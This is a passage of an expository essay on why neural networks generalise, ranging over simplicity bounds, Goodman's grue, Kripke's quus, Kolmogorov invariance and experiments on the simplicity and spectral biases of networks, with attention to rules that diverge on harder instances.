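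Wilson uses these bounds to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples don't simply memorise. He argues that learning works well with a very flexible set of rules and a soft preference for simple ones, and that theorems known for decades already describe this. He says he isn't claiming that deep learning is fully understood. The expected loss in his theorem is the average training loss over possible training sets, so by definition it refers to the training distribution. A preference for simple rules may well help on harder inputs too, but these theorems provide no evidence of it.

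Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, raise another objection that applies even without a shift. A soft preference guarantees good performance only if some rule it favours fits the data. Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. Suppose a function takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. The obvious guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, but *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits, and it gives 9 at input 0 instead of 0. Each function belongs to a family of only 361 members, so a bound based on family size does not distinguish them. The second family looks contrived because somebody built it from the data. If a trainer had chosen it before seeing the data, the bound would have applied to it equally.

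### What would a bound for hard instances need?

Classical theory bounds a rule's error on easy instances, but not the difference between that error and its error on hard instances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that bounding this difference requires assuming some relation between the easy and hard distributions, and that people often name such a relation without checking whether it is plausible.

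Research on domain adaptation, which moves a model from one distribution to another, offers several bounds that might cover harder instances. A common type adds a discrepancy term to the training error. In one standard version, this term is the largest change between training and test in how often two candidate rules disagree. The intended rule and its twin disagree on no easy instances and on all hard ones, so if both are candidates, the discrepancy is 100 per cent and the bound guarantees nothing. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the same happens in the pixel example, where only an irrelevant detail has changed. *ODD* (2025) notes that the terms in bounds of this type, including PAC-Bayes versions, can also be hard to measure. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, find that existing bounds become loose and impossible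 to estimate when the training and test supports do not match, and they propose new definitions of shift to avoid this.

No refinement of these bounds can work from easy labels and unlabelled hard inputs alone. For a yes-or-no question, a rule and its twin give opposite answers on every hard instance, so their error rates there add up to 100 per cent. The data are the same whichever of them is the intended rule, so a limit below 50 per cent that applied to both would be false for at least one. A useful bound has to exclude the twin by assumption or let the learner decline to answer, as in the work on testable learning that *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes.

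Aaronson and colleagues propose an assumption about features, the separate parts of an input such as individual pixels. Their guarantee carries over to a new distribution if all the features that either the correct rule or the learned rule uses are distributed there as they were in training. The other features may change in any way. The guarantee therefore still covers a rule that depends only on the animal when the corner pixel turns yellow, since neither that rule nor the correct one uses the pixel. It doesn't cover the swapping rule, which does use the pixel.

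This helps when the change from training to test doesn't affect the answer, but hard instances often differ in ways that do. In the addition example, the thousands digit is always zero in training, and the true sum depends on it. The condition fails for both Rule A, ordinary addition, and Rule B, which drops the fourth carry. So the theorem gives no guarantee for long sums, even if the model has learned to add perfectly.

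### A guarantee that survives harder questions

Some guarantees, such as the limit on the mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor, require no fixed distribution. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) proves a similar limit for a simpler learner, which receives questions one at a time in an order that an adversary may choose. In the simplest version, every rule starts with weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. For each yes-or-no question, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that give each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. It then sees the correct answer and deletes every rule that got the question wrong.

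The proof tracks the total weight of the remaining rules, which starts at 1 or less. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the rules that gave the wrong answer held at least half of the remaining weight, and the learner deletes them. After *M* mistakes, at most 2<sup>−*M*</sup> is left. The intended rule is never wrong, so its weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup> remains. Hence 2<sup>−*L*</sup> ≤ 2<sup>−*M*</sup>, so *M* ≤ *L*. A learner whose intended rule has 200 bits makes at most 200 mistakes, even if the questions keep getting harder.

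A problem in *Online learning*, a lecture by Blum and Sharma (2025), shows how much the Occam bound depends on independent examples. A device works up to some unknown temperature, a whole number from 0 to 1,023 degrees, and fails above it. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, any limit consistent with enough of them will do. Suppose instead that the temperature rises one degree at a time from 1 to 1,023 and the device never fails. A learner that always picks the lowest consistent limit is wrong at every step, which makes 1,023 mistakes. A learner that takes a majority vote among the consistent limits makes at most ten mistakes, whatever the order of temperatures, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining limits.

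A similar guarantee holds when even the best rule makes mistakes. If the learner halves the weight of a rule that errs instead of deleting it, each mistake the learner makes still removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best rule has 200 bits and makes ten mistakes, the same kind of calculation shows that the learner makes at most 505 mistakes.

The online guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a trained network. McAllester observes that an Occam bound applies to a single simple rule that fits well, however the trainer found it, while the online guarantee requires the learner to track all the rules that do well. No computer can do this for a prior over every possible program.

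Like Solomonoff's predictor, the learner needs the true label after every prediction. Suppose the intended rule is the 220-bit one this time, and a long run of easy questions has left only it and the 200-bit rule. On the first hard question, the learner follows the 200-bit rule, which has a million times more weight, and gets the answer wrong. If it then sees the label, it deletes that rule and makes no further mistakes. Without the label, both weights stay the same, and the learner gets every hard question wrong.

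A person could supply the missing labels, but the proof bounds the learner's disagreements with whatever labels it receives. If the person makes systematic errors on hard questions and a 300-bit rule reproduces all of the person's answers, the learner will disagree with the person at most 300 times, but there is no such limit on how often it will be wrong.

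## Simplest in which language?

A rule has a description length only relative to some language. If a rule takes 200 bits to write and a twin that gives the opposite answer on every hard instance takes 220, the twin is longer only because the language has no shorter way to write it. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used four colour words to show that a change of vocabulary can reverse such a comparison.

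### Grue and bleen

The definitions of grue and bleen use a future date, such as 1 January 2050. Something is grue if it is green and examined before that date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. The definition of bleen is the same with green and blue swapped. An object does not have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before 2050, which are green under the first and blue under the second.

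The obvious reply is that the green hypothesis is simpler, because the definition of grue needs a date and a condition. But imagine someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words and has to learn "green" and "blue" from definitions:

| Word | Examined before 2050 | Not examined before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Grue, for an English speaker | green | blue |
| Bleen, for an English speaker | blue | green |
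| Green, for a grue speaker | grue | bleen |
| Blue, for a grue speaker | bleen | grue |

For the grue speaker, "green" is the complicated word. The definitions have the same form in both directions, so defining "green" in the grue speaker's language takes as many extra bits as defining "grue" in English. If the date and the condition take 20 bits, a simplicity prior favors green emeralds by about a million to one in English and grue emeralds by the same odds in the other language. Both speakers prefer the simpler hypothesis, so that preference can't determine which of them is right.

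*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the open problems for Solomonoff's method of prediction. It says that Solomonoff's theory overcomes these problems, but concedes that the existing arguments will probably not convince the scientific world.

The same exchange works for any yes-or-no rule and its twin, since reversing either one's answers on hard instances gives the other. A language that starts with the twin needs the extra 20 bits to express the intended rule.

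### Quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke brought the problem to arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the case that Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells, someone has so far added only numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic asks how they know that by "+" they didn't always mean a different function, quus:

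$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If they meant quus, the right answer is 5. Quus agrees with addition on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as writing, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

Kripke asked what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition. He thought simplicity was irrelevant to this question, because we can't weigh two hypotheses until we know what fact they are about. A trainer, by contrast, knows that addition is the intended rule, but the learner receives only the examples, and quus fits them too.

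Quus is a rule that switches at a difficulty threshold, if we measure difficulty by the size of the numbers. As the philosopher Sprevak describes it, quus matches addition on all sums below those already computed and diverges for higher numbers, so the threshold can be wherever the examples stop. How we measure difficulty also matters. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* switches when the sum reaches 57, so it gives 5 for 30 + 30, whereas Kripke's version gives 60. A training set with every pair of numbers below 57 would rule out the encyclopedia's version but not Kripke's.

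### Is there something wrong with the strange words?

Many people first object that grue isn't a genuine quality, because its definition mentions a particular time. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to restrict induction to "purely qualitative" properties, which involve no particular time or place. Goodman replied that whether a property is purely qualitative also depends on the starting vocabulary, since a grue speaker has to mention a particular time to define "green".

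A better version of the complaint is that we can see an emerald is green without knowing the date, but we need a calendar to tell whether it is grue. This difference is real for observers like us, but it doesn't carry over to rules that change with difficulty, because anyone who reads "68 + 57" can see that the numbers are above 56. The definition of quus also contains no time or place, only a number, and we can't reject every rule that contains a threshold. Many countries, for example, tax income above a certain amount at a higher rate. If a model trained only on incomes below that amount learned the simpler rule, without the threshold, it would miscalculate the tax on higher incomes.

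Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have often projected "green", that is, used it to extend a pattern from examined cases to unexamined ones, and have hardly ever projected "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict elsewhere, Goodman rejects the one with the less entrenched word. This breaks the tie and favours addition over quus. But entrenchment records how often people have projected a word, whether or not their predictions were correct. Every correct prediction before 2050 that the next emerald would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue, so a community that had always used "grue" could defend its habit in the same way. Also, the habits that matter to a trainer are the learner's, and a network that starts from random parameters has none.

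In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) looked for a distinction less dependent on human habits, and held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he counted every set of possible objects as a property. Grue is then a property just as green is, so he needed naturalness to set green apart.

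Lewis wanted to distinguish natural properties from others partly because simplicity is too easy to achieve without the distinction. Any theory *S*, however complicated, can be shortened to "everything is *F*" by introducing a word *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where *S* is true. Lewis's remedy is to compare theories only after writing them in words for perfectly natural properties. He admits that saying what makes a formulation simple remains a difficult, unsolved problem, but he thinks it would be hopeless if every vocabulary were as good as every other.

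Lewis also applied naturalness to Kripke's puzzle. Adding is less natural than having a unit of electric charge, which is perfectly natural. "Quadding" isn't perfectly unnatural, but it is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. If someone's behaviour fits both, the right interpretation is that they intend to add.

Even if Lewis is right about this, his principle is a guide to interpreting a thinker, not to predicting what the thinker will do next. He denies that "we're built to take a special interest in natural properties". So it may be correct to describe someone who has done only small sums as adding, but that doesn't predict what a network will print for 68 + 57. A trainer who applied Lewis's default to a network would conclude from the easy sums alone that it was adding.

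A more modest reply relies on facts about each case rather than a general standard of simplicity. *The Material Theory of Induction* argues that when an appeal to simplicity works, it stands in for background facts that justify the inference. With emeralds, the background might be that their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, which don't depend on when anyone examines the stone. That is a good reason to expect emeralds to be green in 2050, whichever words we use. Similarly, we know that addition treats the tenth column in the same way as the second. These facts give the trainer reason to believe that a rule is correct, but they affect which rule the learner ends up with only if something builds them into the learner.

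### The invariance theorem

Algorithmic information theory, the study of description length in bits, has its own reply to worries about language. Let *K<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* in language *U*, the length of its shortest program there. The invariance theorem is that for any two suitable general-purpose languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c<sub>UV</sub>* such that

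$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) gives a short proof for rules. The proof uses an interpreter for *V* written in *U*, which is a program that reads and runs *V* programs. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest *V* program for a rule produces a *U* program for the same rule. The same interpreter works for every rule, so its length is a constant. An interpreter for *U* written in *V* gives the other half of the theorem.

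For example, a language with a command for quus and none for addition can still express addition. A program can add column by column, which only requires adding digits and carries, and quus gives the correct sums for those. Writing out this procedure takes a fixed number of bits, so the missing command lengthens a program that uses addition by at most that many bits, however long the program is.

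*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to Lisp and Python, and points out that not every general-purpose programming language is suitable. One unsuitable language accepts input only as a row of ones. A number that normally takes 20 bits could take up to about a million ones, so no fixed constant covers the difference.

The theorem is useful for long objects. Andrei Kolmogorov, who helped found the theory, expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was practically unique. The novel takes millions of bits even after compression, so a difference of a few hundred is negligible.

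But a few hundred bits can decide between two rules. Suppose that *U* and *V* differ by up to 500 bits, and that in *U* the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and a rival takes 1,030. Under the theorem, the intended rule could then take 1,500 bits in *V* and the rival 530. *U* favours the intended rule by 30 bits, or about a billion to one, while *V* favours the rival by 970 bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the complexity multiplies the prior weight by a constant. A 500-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, which has 151 digits.

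Training data can overcome a preference of 970 bits if the two rules disagree on enough training examples. If each rule gives its own answers a probability of 0.9, every example on which the intended rule is right and the rival is wrong multiplies the odds in favor of the intended rule by nine. This adds 3.17 bits, so about 306 such examples cancel the preference. If the rules agree on every easy example, each one provides zero bits, so adding more of them cannot correct a bad choice of language.

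A bad language is also easy to construct. Suppose the intended rule takes 200 bits in a language *U* and its twin takes 220. We can define a language *V* in which the single-bit program 0 means the twin, and a program that begins with 1 means whatever the rest of it means in *U*. *V* can express everything that *U* can, and nothing takes more than one extra bit. But in *V* the twin takes 1 bit and the intended rule takes 201. This is Lewis's trick with the word *F*, applied to a programming language. The theorem still holds, because the constant only has to be finite. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that it can be arbitrarily large.

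One way to exclude contrived languages such as *V* is to require that a language have a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that this only moves the choice to the reference language. The paper also shows that the choice matters more when corrective evidence never arrives. For Solomonoff's predictor, which is given the right answer after each prediction, a change of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. There is no such result for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a similar prior to choose actions. One bad choice of language gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior", under which it expects disaster if it departs from a fixed course of action, so it never departs from that course and never finds out that the disaster wouldn't have happened.

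*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) returns to a bolder proposal to use the universe itself as the reference machine and measure a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. Like Lewis's naturalness, this would make simplicity a fact about the world, although the paper acknowledges difficulties with the definition. Adopting this definition still wouldn't make a network prefer rules that are simple in this sense.

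### How much weight do switching rules get?

In an ordinary language, one not designed to make deviant rules short, a preference for short rules counts heavily against rules like quus. Suppose we grade instances by difficulty as 1, 2, 3 and so on. A rule that follows the intended rule at first and does something else from difficulty *d* onwards needs all the bits of the intended rule, *c* more bits for the instruction to switch, and enough bits to specify *d*.

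A convenient code uses log₂(*d*(*d* + 1)) bits for the number *d*, ignoring rounding up to whole bits. A rule that switches at *d* then needs *c* + log₂(*d*(*d* + 1)) more bits than the intended rule, so its weight is 2<sup>−*c*</sup>/(*d*(*d* + 1)) times as large. With *c* = 10, a switch at difficulty 100 needs 23.3 extra bits.

If the trainer has reliable labels for every difficulty up to *D*, the data eliminate every rule that switches at *D* or earlier. Infinitely many rules remain, but we can add up their weights exactly, because 1/(*d*(*d* + 1)) equals 1/*d* − 1/(*d* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel:

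$$\sum_{d=D+1}^{\infty} \frac{2^{-c}}{d(d+1)} = 2^{-c}\sum_{d=D+1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d+1}\right) = \frac{2^{-c}}{D+1}.$$

With *c* = 10 and *D* = 99, all the remaining switching rules together have 1/102,400 of the weight of the intended rule. Including every possible behaviour after the switch doesn't raise this total. In that case, *c* counts only the bits for the instruction to switch, each behaviour has its own description on top of that, and the weights of all the behaviours add up to at most 1.

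By the same formula, reliable labels up to difficulty 999 would reduce the remaining weight to about 1 in a million. If the rule does switch beyond difficulty 99, there is a 90 per cent chance that it switches before 1,000, so a few reliable labels just beyond the tested range would be especially valuable.

The total depends on how the language writes thresholds, though. The code above uses 19.9 bits for the number 1,000, but many languages have a shorter way to write round numbers. If a language uses only 8 bits for it, the rule that switches at 1,000 is 18 bits longer than the intended rule and has 1/262,144 of its weight. After tests up to 999, that single rule has about four times the weight the formula gives to all the remaining switching rules combined.

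### A threshold that needs no number

The calculation is least reassuring when the learner's language already has a short way to express the switch. The most worrying case is a switch at the point where the labellers begin to make mistakes. A learner trained on a lot of human writing may already represent what people find difficult and what they get wrong. The rule "give the true answer until the labellers begin to err, then give theirs" doesn't have to specify a number for that point.

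Suppose this switch adds a total of 5 bits to the rule's length. The rule then has 1/32 of the intended rule's weight, compared with about one ten-millionth for an arbitrary switch at difficulty 100. The 5 bits are only an illustration. The actual number depends on how the learner represents people and their mistakes, and it doesn't have to be positive. Rule C, which gives whatever the hurried person would write for a sum, contains no explicit switch, but it is wrong wherever the person is. If the learner's language has a shorter expression for the person's answers than for the true sums, the prior gives C more weight than the intended rule.

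Testing at higher difficulties doesn't reduce the weight of such a rule as it does for rules with arbitrary thresholds. Labels are trustworthy only up to the difficulty where the labellers begin to err, so this rule's threshold always lies just beyond the hardest instance the trainer can check. Hiring better labellers will expose a rule tied to the old labellers' mistakes. But a rule that refers to whoever supplies the labels will then switch at a higher difficulty, again just beyond what the trainer can check.

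### What sets the language of a network?

A trained network doesn't store its rule as a program in Lisp or Python. The closest thing it has to a language is whatever makes some rules easier for it to represent and for training to find.

Part of this comes from the architecture, the way the network's computations fit together. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of parameters at every position, so a rule that treats the top-left corner differently needs something extra. In Python, a loop that carries through any number of columns is short, but a network with a fixed number of layers and no loop has to do all the carrying within those layers. Rule B, which drops the fourth carry in a row, takes more bits than ordinary addition in Python, but a rule that carries through only a limited number of columns may well be easier for such a network. That would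 fit the behaviour of Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which seem to look only one column ahead for a carry.

The architecture can also create a threshold in a network's behaviour. Some transformers have a separate set of parameters for each position in the input. If no training example is longer than 50 symbols, training never fits the parameters for position 51 to data. The network's behaviour can change there even though it contains no instruction to switch.

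The encoding of the data also matters. If the answer starts with the units digit, the network can work out each digit from one column and one carry. If it starts with the leading digit, the network may have to follow a carry through the whole sum before it writes anything. Or suppose a model reads digits in groups of up to three, so that every number up to 999 is a single symbol and every larger number is two or more. With a training set of three-digit sums, the boundary between easy and hard instances then coincides with a difference that the encoding makes obvious, much as the definition of "grue" includes a date.

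Pretraining, the broad training that most language models receive first, changes the language again. Zhu and colleagues' bounds for fine-tuned models counted only the bits in the update. In effect, the pretrained model was the language, and a rule was short if it took only a small change to the model. Goodman's entrenchment fits this situation better than it fits a network with random parameters. People use ordinary addition far more often than quus in human text, so a model trained on that text should need a smaller change to learn addition. But the same text also contains many human mistakes, so reproducing a labeller's errors may also take only a small change.

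Trainers choose the architecture, the encoding and the pretraining data, but they can't look up which rules are short in the resulting language. To find out, they have to train networks and measure which rules the networks learn.

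## What kind of simplicity do neural networks favour?

One way to see which rules a network favours, without training it, is to set its weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) at random, record which rule it computes, and repeat this many millions of times. A rule that comes up often is produced by a large share of the possible weight settings. Training searches among those settings, so it should be more likely to end on such a rule. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the map from weight settings to rules the "parameter-function map" in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

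A single artificial neuron shows how uneven the shares can be. A neuron with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, can be set to output 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. If all seven weights are negative, the sum is never above zero, so the neuron always outputs 0. When each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens one time in 2⁷, or 128. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so flipping a coin for each output would produce the same rule only once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

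### Random weights and simple rules

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used seven inputs, but with a network of two hidden layers of 40 units each. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, called the activation function. They used the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible rules. In their largest experiment, they drew 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each rule appeared.

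The *r*-th most common rule had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. Under this law, the most common rule comes up about 1.1 per cent of the time and the hundredth about 0.011 per cent. If the law holds for every rule, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion samples are too few to detect a probability much below one in ten billion, so the experiment covers only about eight of those orders and the rest is extrapolation.

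*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, measures a rule's complexity by how well its answers compress. The answers to all 128 inputs are listed in binary order, from 0000000 to 1111111, to form a string. Following the Lempel–Ziv method, the string is read from left to right and cut into words, each ending as soon as it forms a pattern that has not appeared before. The score is seven times the number of words, averaged over both reading directions. The rule "copy the last input" gives 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and everything else, so it scores 21. The two constant rules score 7 by definition. The highest score in a sample of 100 million random strings was 179.

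All the common rules had low scores. This agrees with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the rule *f*, *K̃*(*f*) is its measured complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. The bound limits how common a complex rule can be. It doesn't require every simple rule to be common, and some are not.

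The published version of the preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), explains why the strength of the bias matters. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules. If it also halves the probability of each rule, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a rule of high complexity as one of low complexity. They found roughly this for a standard network. If the bias were slightly weaker, so that each bit multiplied the probability by 2<sup>−0.9</sup> instead of 2<sup>−1</sup>, rules with 100 more bits of complexity would, as a group, be 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as likely as the simpler ones.

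### From random networks to trained ones

These probabilities form a prior over rules, and the prior is useful only if trained networks follow it. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on a random 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random would get half the test inputs right. The trained networks did much better when the target rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

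Mingard and colleagues then predicted the complexity of the rules that training would find, without using any results from training. As in the proof of the Occam bound, a rule with an error rate of ε fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. With ε at 10 per cent and *m* at 64, that is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate rules and multiplied the average by the level's prior probability. The predictions closely followed the results of 1,000 training runs for several targets and sizes of training set.

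This prediction groups together all rules of the same complexity. For one target rule, Valle Pérez and colleagues also estimated how often training found each individual rule and how often random weights that fit the data would produce it. The two probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. The team used two variants of gradient descent because the plain version did not fit the training set perfectly. They call the results promising evidence that training behaves like random sampling from the weights that fit the data, but say that the question needs much more work.

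With 64 examples, the rule that the standard network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. This should worry a trainer who has only easy instances, because a rule can fit all the data and still leave out part of what the trainer intended. The experiment didn't test the network on harder instances, since its training and test inputs were random halves of the same set.

### Networks with a weaker bias

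If we only observe networks that prefer simple rules and generalise well, some other property could explain their success. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the simplicity bias by drawing the initial weights of ten-layer networks from distributions of different widths. The networks used the tanh activation function, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1.

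When the weights are small, the signals from two inputs become more similar as they pass through the layers. Large weights amplify the differences, so even similar inputs can produce unrelated answers, a behaviour physicists call the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinite depth and very large weights, each answer is an independent coin flip, so every rule has the same probability and no bias remains.

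When the network's weights were drawn from a distribution eight times as wide as the standard one, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. But the average rule has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest rules had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Complex rules were so numerous that the network typically learned one more complex than the target, despite its preference for simple rules. It generalised much worse than the standard network on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones.

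Larger initial weights and more layers also hurt generalisation on two image datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Mingard and colleagues couldn't compute the full prediction for images, so they used a rougher measure of complexity, an estimate of how often a small change to an image changes the network's answer. Changing the spread of the initial weights can also alter how training proceeds, so these experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the prior. The successful prediction for Boolean rules, in both the standard and the chaotic network, is stronger evidence that the prior matters.

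### What the referees disputed

The journal's *Peer Review File* records a long disagreement about how far these results extend. One referee called the seven-input network extremely unrealistic and suggested a title that would restrict the claim to networks of that size. Mingard and colleagues replied that the puzzle is already present in the small network, which generalises even though it can fit the data in an enormous number of ways. They compared it with the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism. The referee was not persuaded. Mingard and colleagues then added an experiment with 128 inputs, in which a standard network generalised on simple rules but not on complex ones, and a network with slightly larger weights did not generalise at all.

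Another referee asked what the work added to existing theory, which already explains generalisation in extremely wide networks. That theory describes a network's bias as a list of patterns that it learns at different speeds, and predicts good generalisation when the target consists mainly of patterns the network learns quickly. Mingard and colleagues replied that this measures how well a network suits a task but doesn't explain why it suits so many real tasks. They argued that explaining this also requires examining the rules that the network could have learned but didn't. The referee was satisfied and recommended publication.

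The small network is good evidence that a network can strongly prefer simple rules before any training. It is weaker evidence about language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that training adds to the initial one. A pretrained model also starts fine-tuning with weights that are far from random, so a prior computed from random weights may not describe which rule it will learn next.

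### Low frequencies first

For inputs that vary continuously, frequency gives a different measure of simplicity. We can write a curve as a sum of waves, in which low-frequency waves change more slowly with the input than high-frequency ones. Networks tend to fit the low-frequency part of their target earlier in training, which is called spectral bias.

Rahaman and colleagues, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), trained networks on a target made of ten waves. The networks fitted the slow waves first, both when all ten had the same height and when the height rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. In the second case, fitting the fast waves first would have reduced the error more. When the researchers disturbed the weights of trained networks, the high-frequency parts of the learned function deteriorated much more easily than the low-frequency parts, which suggests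 that the high-frequency parts need many weights to be set precisely.

The theory of very wide networks gives an explanation. Write the remaining error after training time *t* as a sum of patterns φ<sub>*k*</sub>, with coefficients α<sub>*k*</sub>(*t*). In the simplest version of the theory, each coefficient shrinks at its own fixed rate:

$$f_t - f^* = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\,\phi_k, \qquad \alpha_k(t) = \alpha_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}.$$

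Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the function the network computes at time *t*, *f*\* is the function it would eventually reach, and λ<sub>*k*</sub> is large for low frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that, in a setting of this kind, learning a wave of frequency *k* takes time proportional to *k*². If so, when the error at frequency 1 has fallen to 1 per cent of its starting value, the error at frequency 10 is still about 95 per cent of its starting value. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), the theory explains spectral bias only in certain situations.

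What counts as a low frequency, and so as simple, depends on the family of patterns chosen, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias for any suitable family and notes that experiments on ReLU networks have found it both for ordinary waves and for a family derived from a Gaussian kernel.

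If the training data contain every frequency clearly, spectral bias affects only the order of learning, and a network that trains for long enough fits them all. When the data are ambiguous, it can also affect the final rule. Suppose every training input is a whole number and the labels follow cos(0.2π*x*). The faster wave cos(1.8π*x*) has the same values at whole numbers, but at *x* = 0.5 the slow wave gives 0.95 and the fast one gives −0.95. Because a network fits slow waves first, it should reach zero error with the slow wave, leaving no error to push it towards the fast one. Its predictions between whole numbers will then be accurate only if the slow wave was the intended rule.

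A preference for low frequencies does less to determine a network's predictions outside the range of its training data. The straight line *y* = *x* and the slow wave *y* = 10 sin(*x*/10) differ by less than 0.2 per cent between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but at *x* = 30 the line gives 30 and the wave gives 1.4. Both are smooth, so a general preference for smooth functions isn't enough to predict which one a network trained between 0 and 1 will follow at *x* = 30.

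Lower frequencies aren't always better on real images either. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed spectral bias in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near examples of each class. A good classifier apparently varies little among similar pictures of the same thing and changes quickly elsewhere, and a single average over all inputs would hide this difference.

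### Sensitivity to single bits

For inputs made of zeros and ones, researchers often measure sensitivity instead. They flip each bit of an input in turn and count how many flips change the rule's answer. The rule's average sensitivity is this count averaged over all inputs.

With seven input bits, a rule that copies one of them has an average sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Parity, which outputs whether the number of ones is odd, has an average sensitivity of 7, because every flip changes the output. Majority, which outputs whether at least four bits are ones, has an average sensitivity of about 2.19. A flip can change its output only when the input has exactly three or four ones. This is true of 70 of the 128 possible inputs, and for each of them exactly four flips change the output, so the average is 280/128.

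Sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If we write a rule's answers as 1 and −1, we can express any rule as a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some of the inputs. The frequency of each parity is the number of inputs it uses. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the average frequency, weighted by these squares, equals the average sensitivity. The table gives the values for seven inputs:

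| Rule | Average sensitivity | Share of squared weights at frequency 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one input | 1 | 100% |
| Majority | 2.19 | 68% |
| Random answers (expected values) | 3.5 | 6% |
| Parity | 7 | 0% |

The differences in average sensitivity between these rules grow with the length of the input. For inputs of length 101, the average sensitivity of copying is still 1, while majority's is about 8 and parity's is 101.

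The preprint by Mingard and colleagues describes two earlier studies of sensitivity. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd found that networks with random weights produce rules that are, on average, much less sensitive than rules drawn at random. Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar bias towards low sensitivity in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They also found that sensitivity correlated well with other measures of complexity.

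We should expect such correlations over large samples of rules. A typical rule has 128 unrelated answers, so it compresses badly and is sensitive, while a constant rule scores low on every measure. But a trainer needs to know about a few particular rules that fit the data, and the measures can rank those rules differently.

### Short but sensitive

Parity is the clearest case where measures of simplicity disagree. In an ordinary programming language, a very short program can compute it by adding up the inputs and reporting whether the total is odd, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But it has the highest possible sensitivity and consists entirely of the highest frequency. A learner biased towards short programs would therefore favour parity, while one biased towards low sensitivity would favour almost any other function over it.

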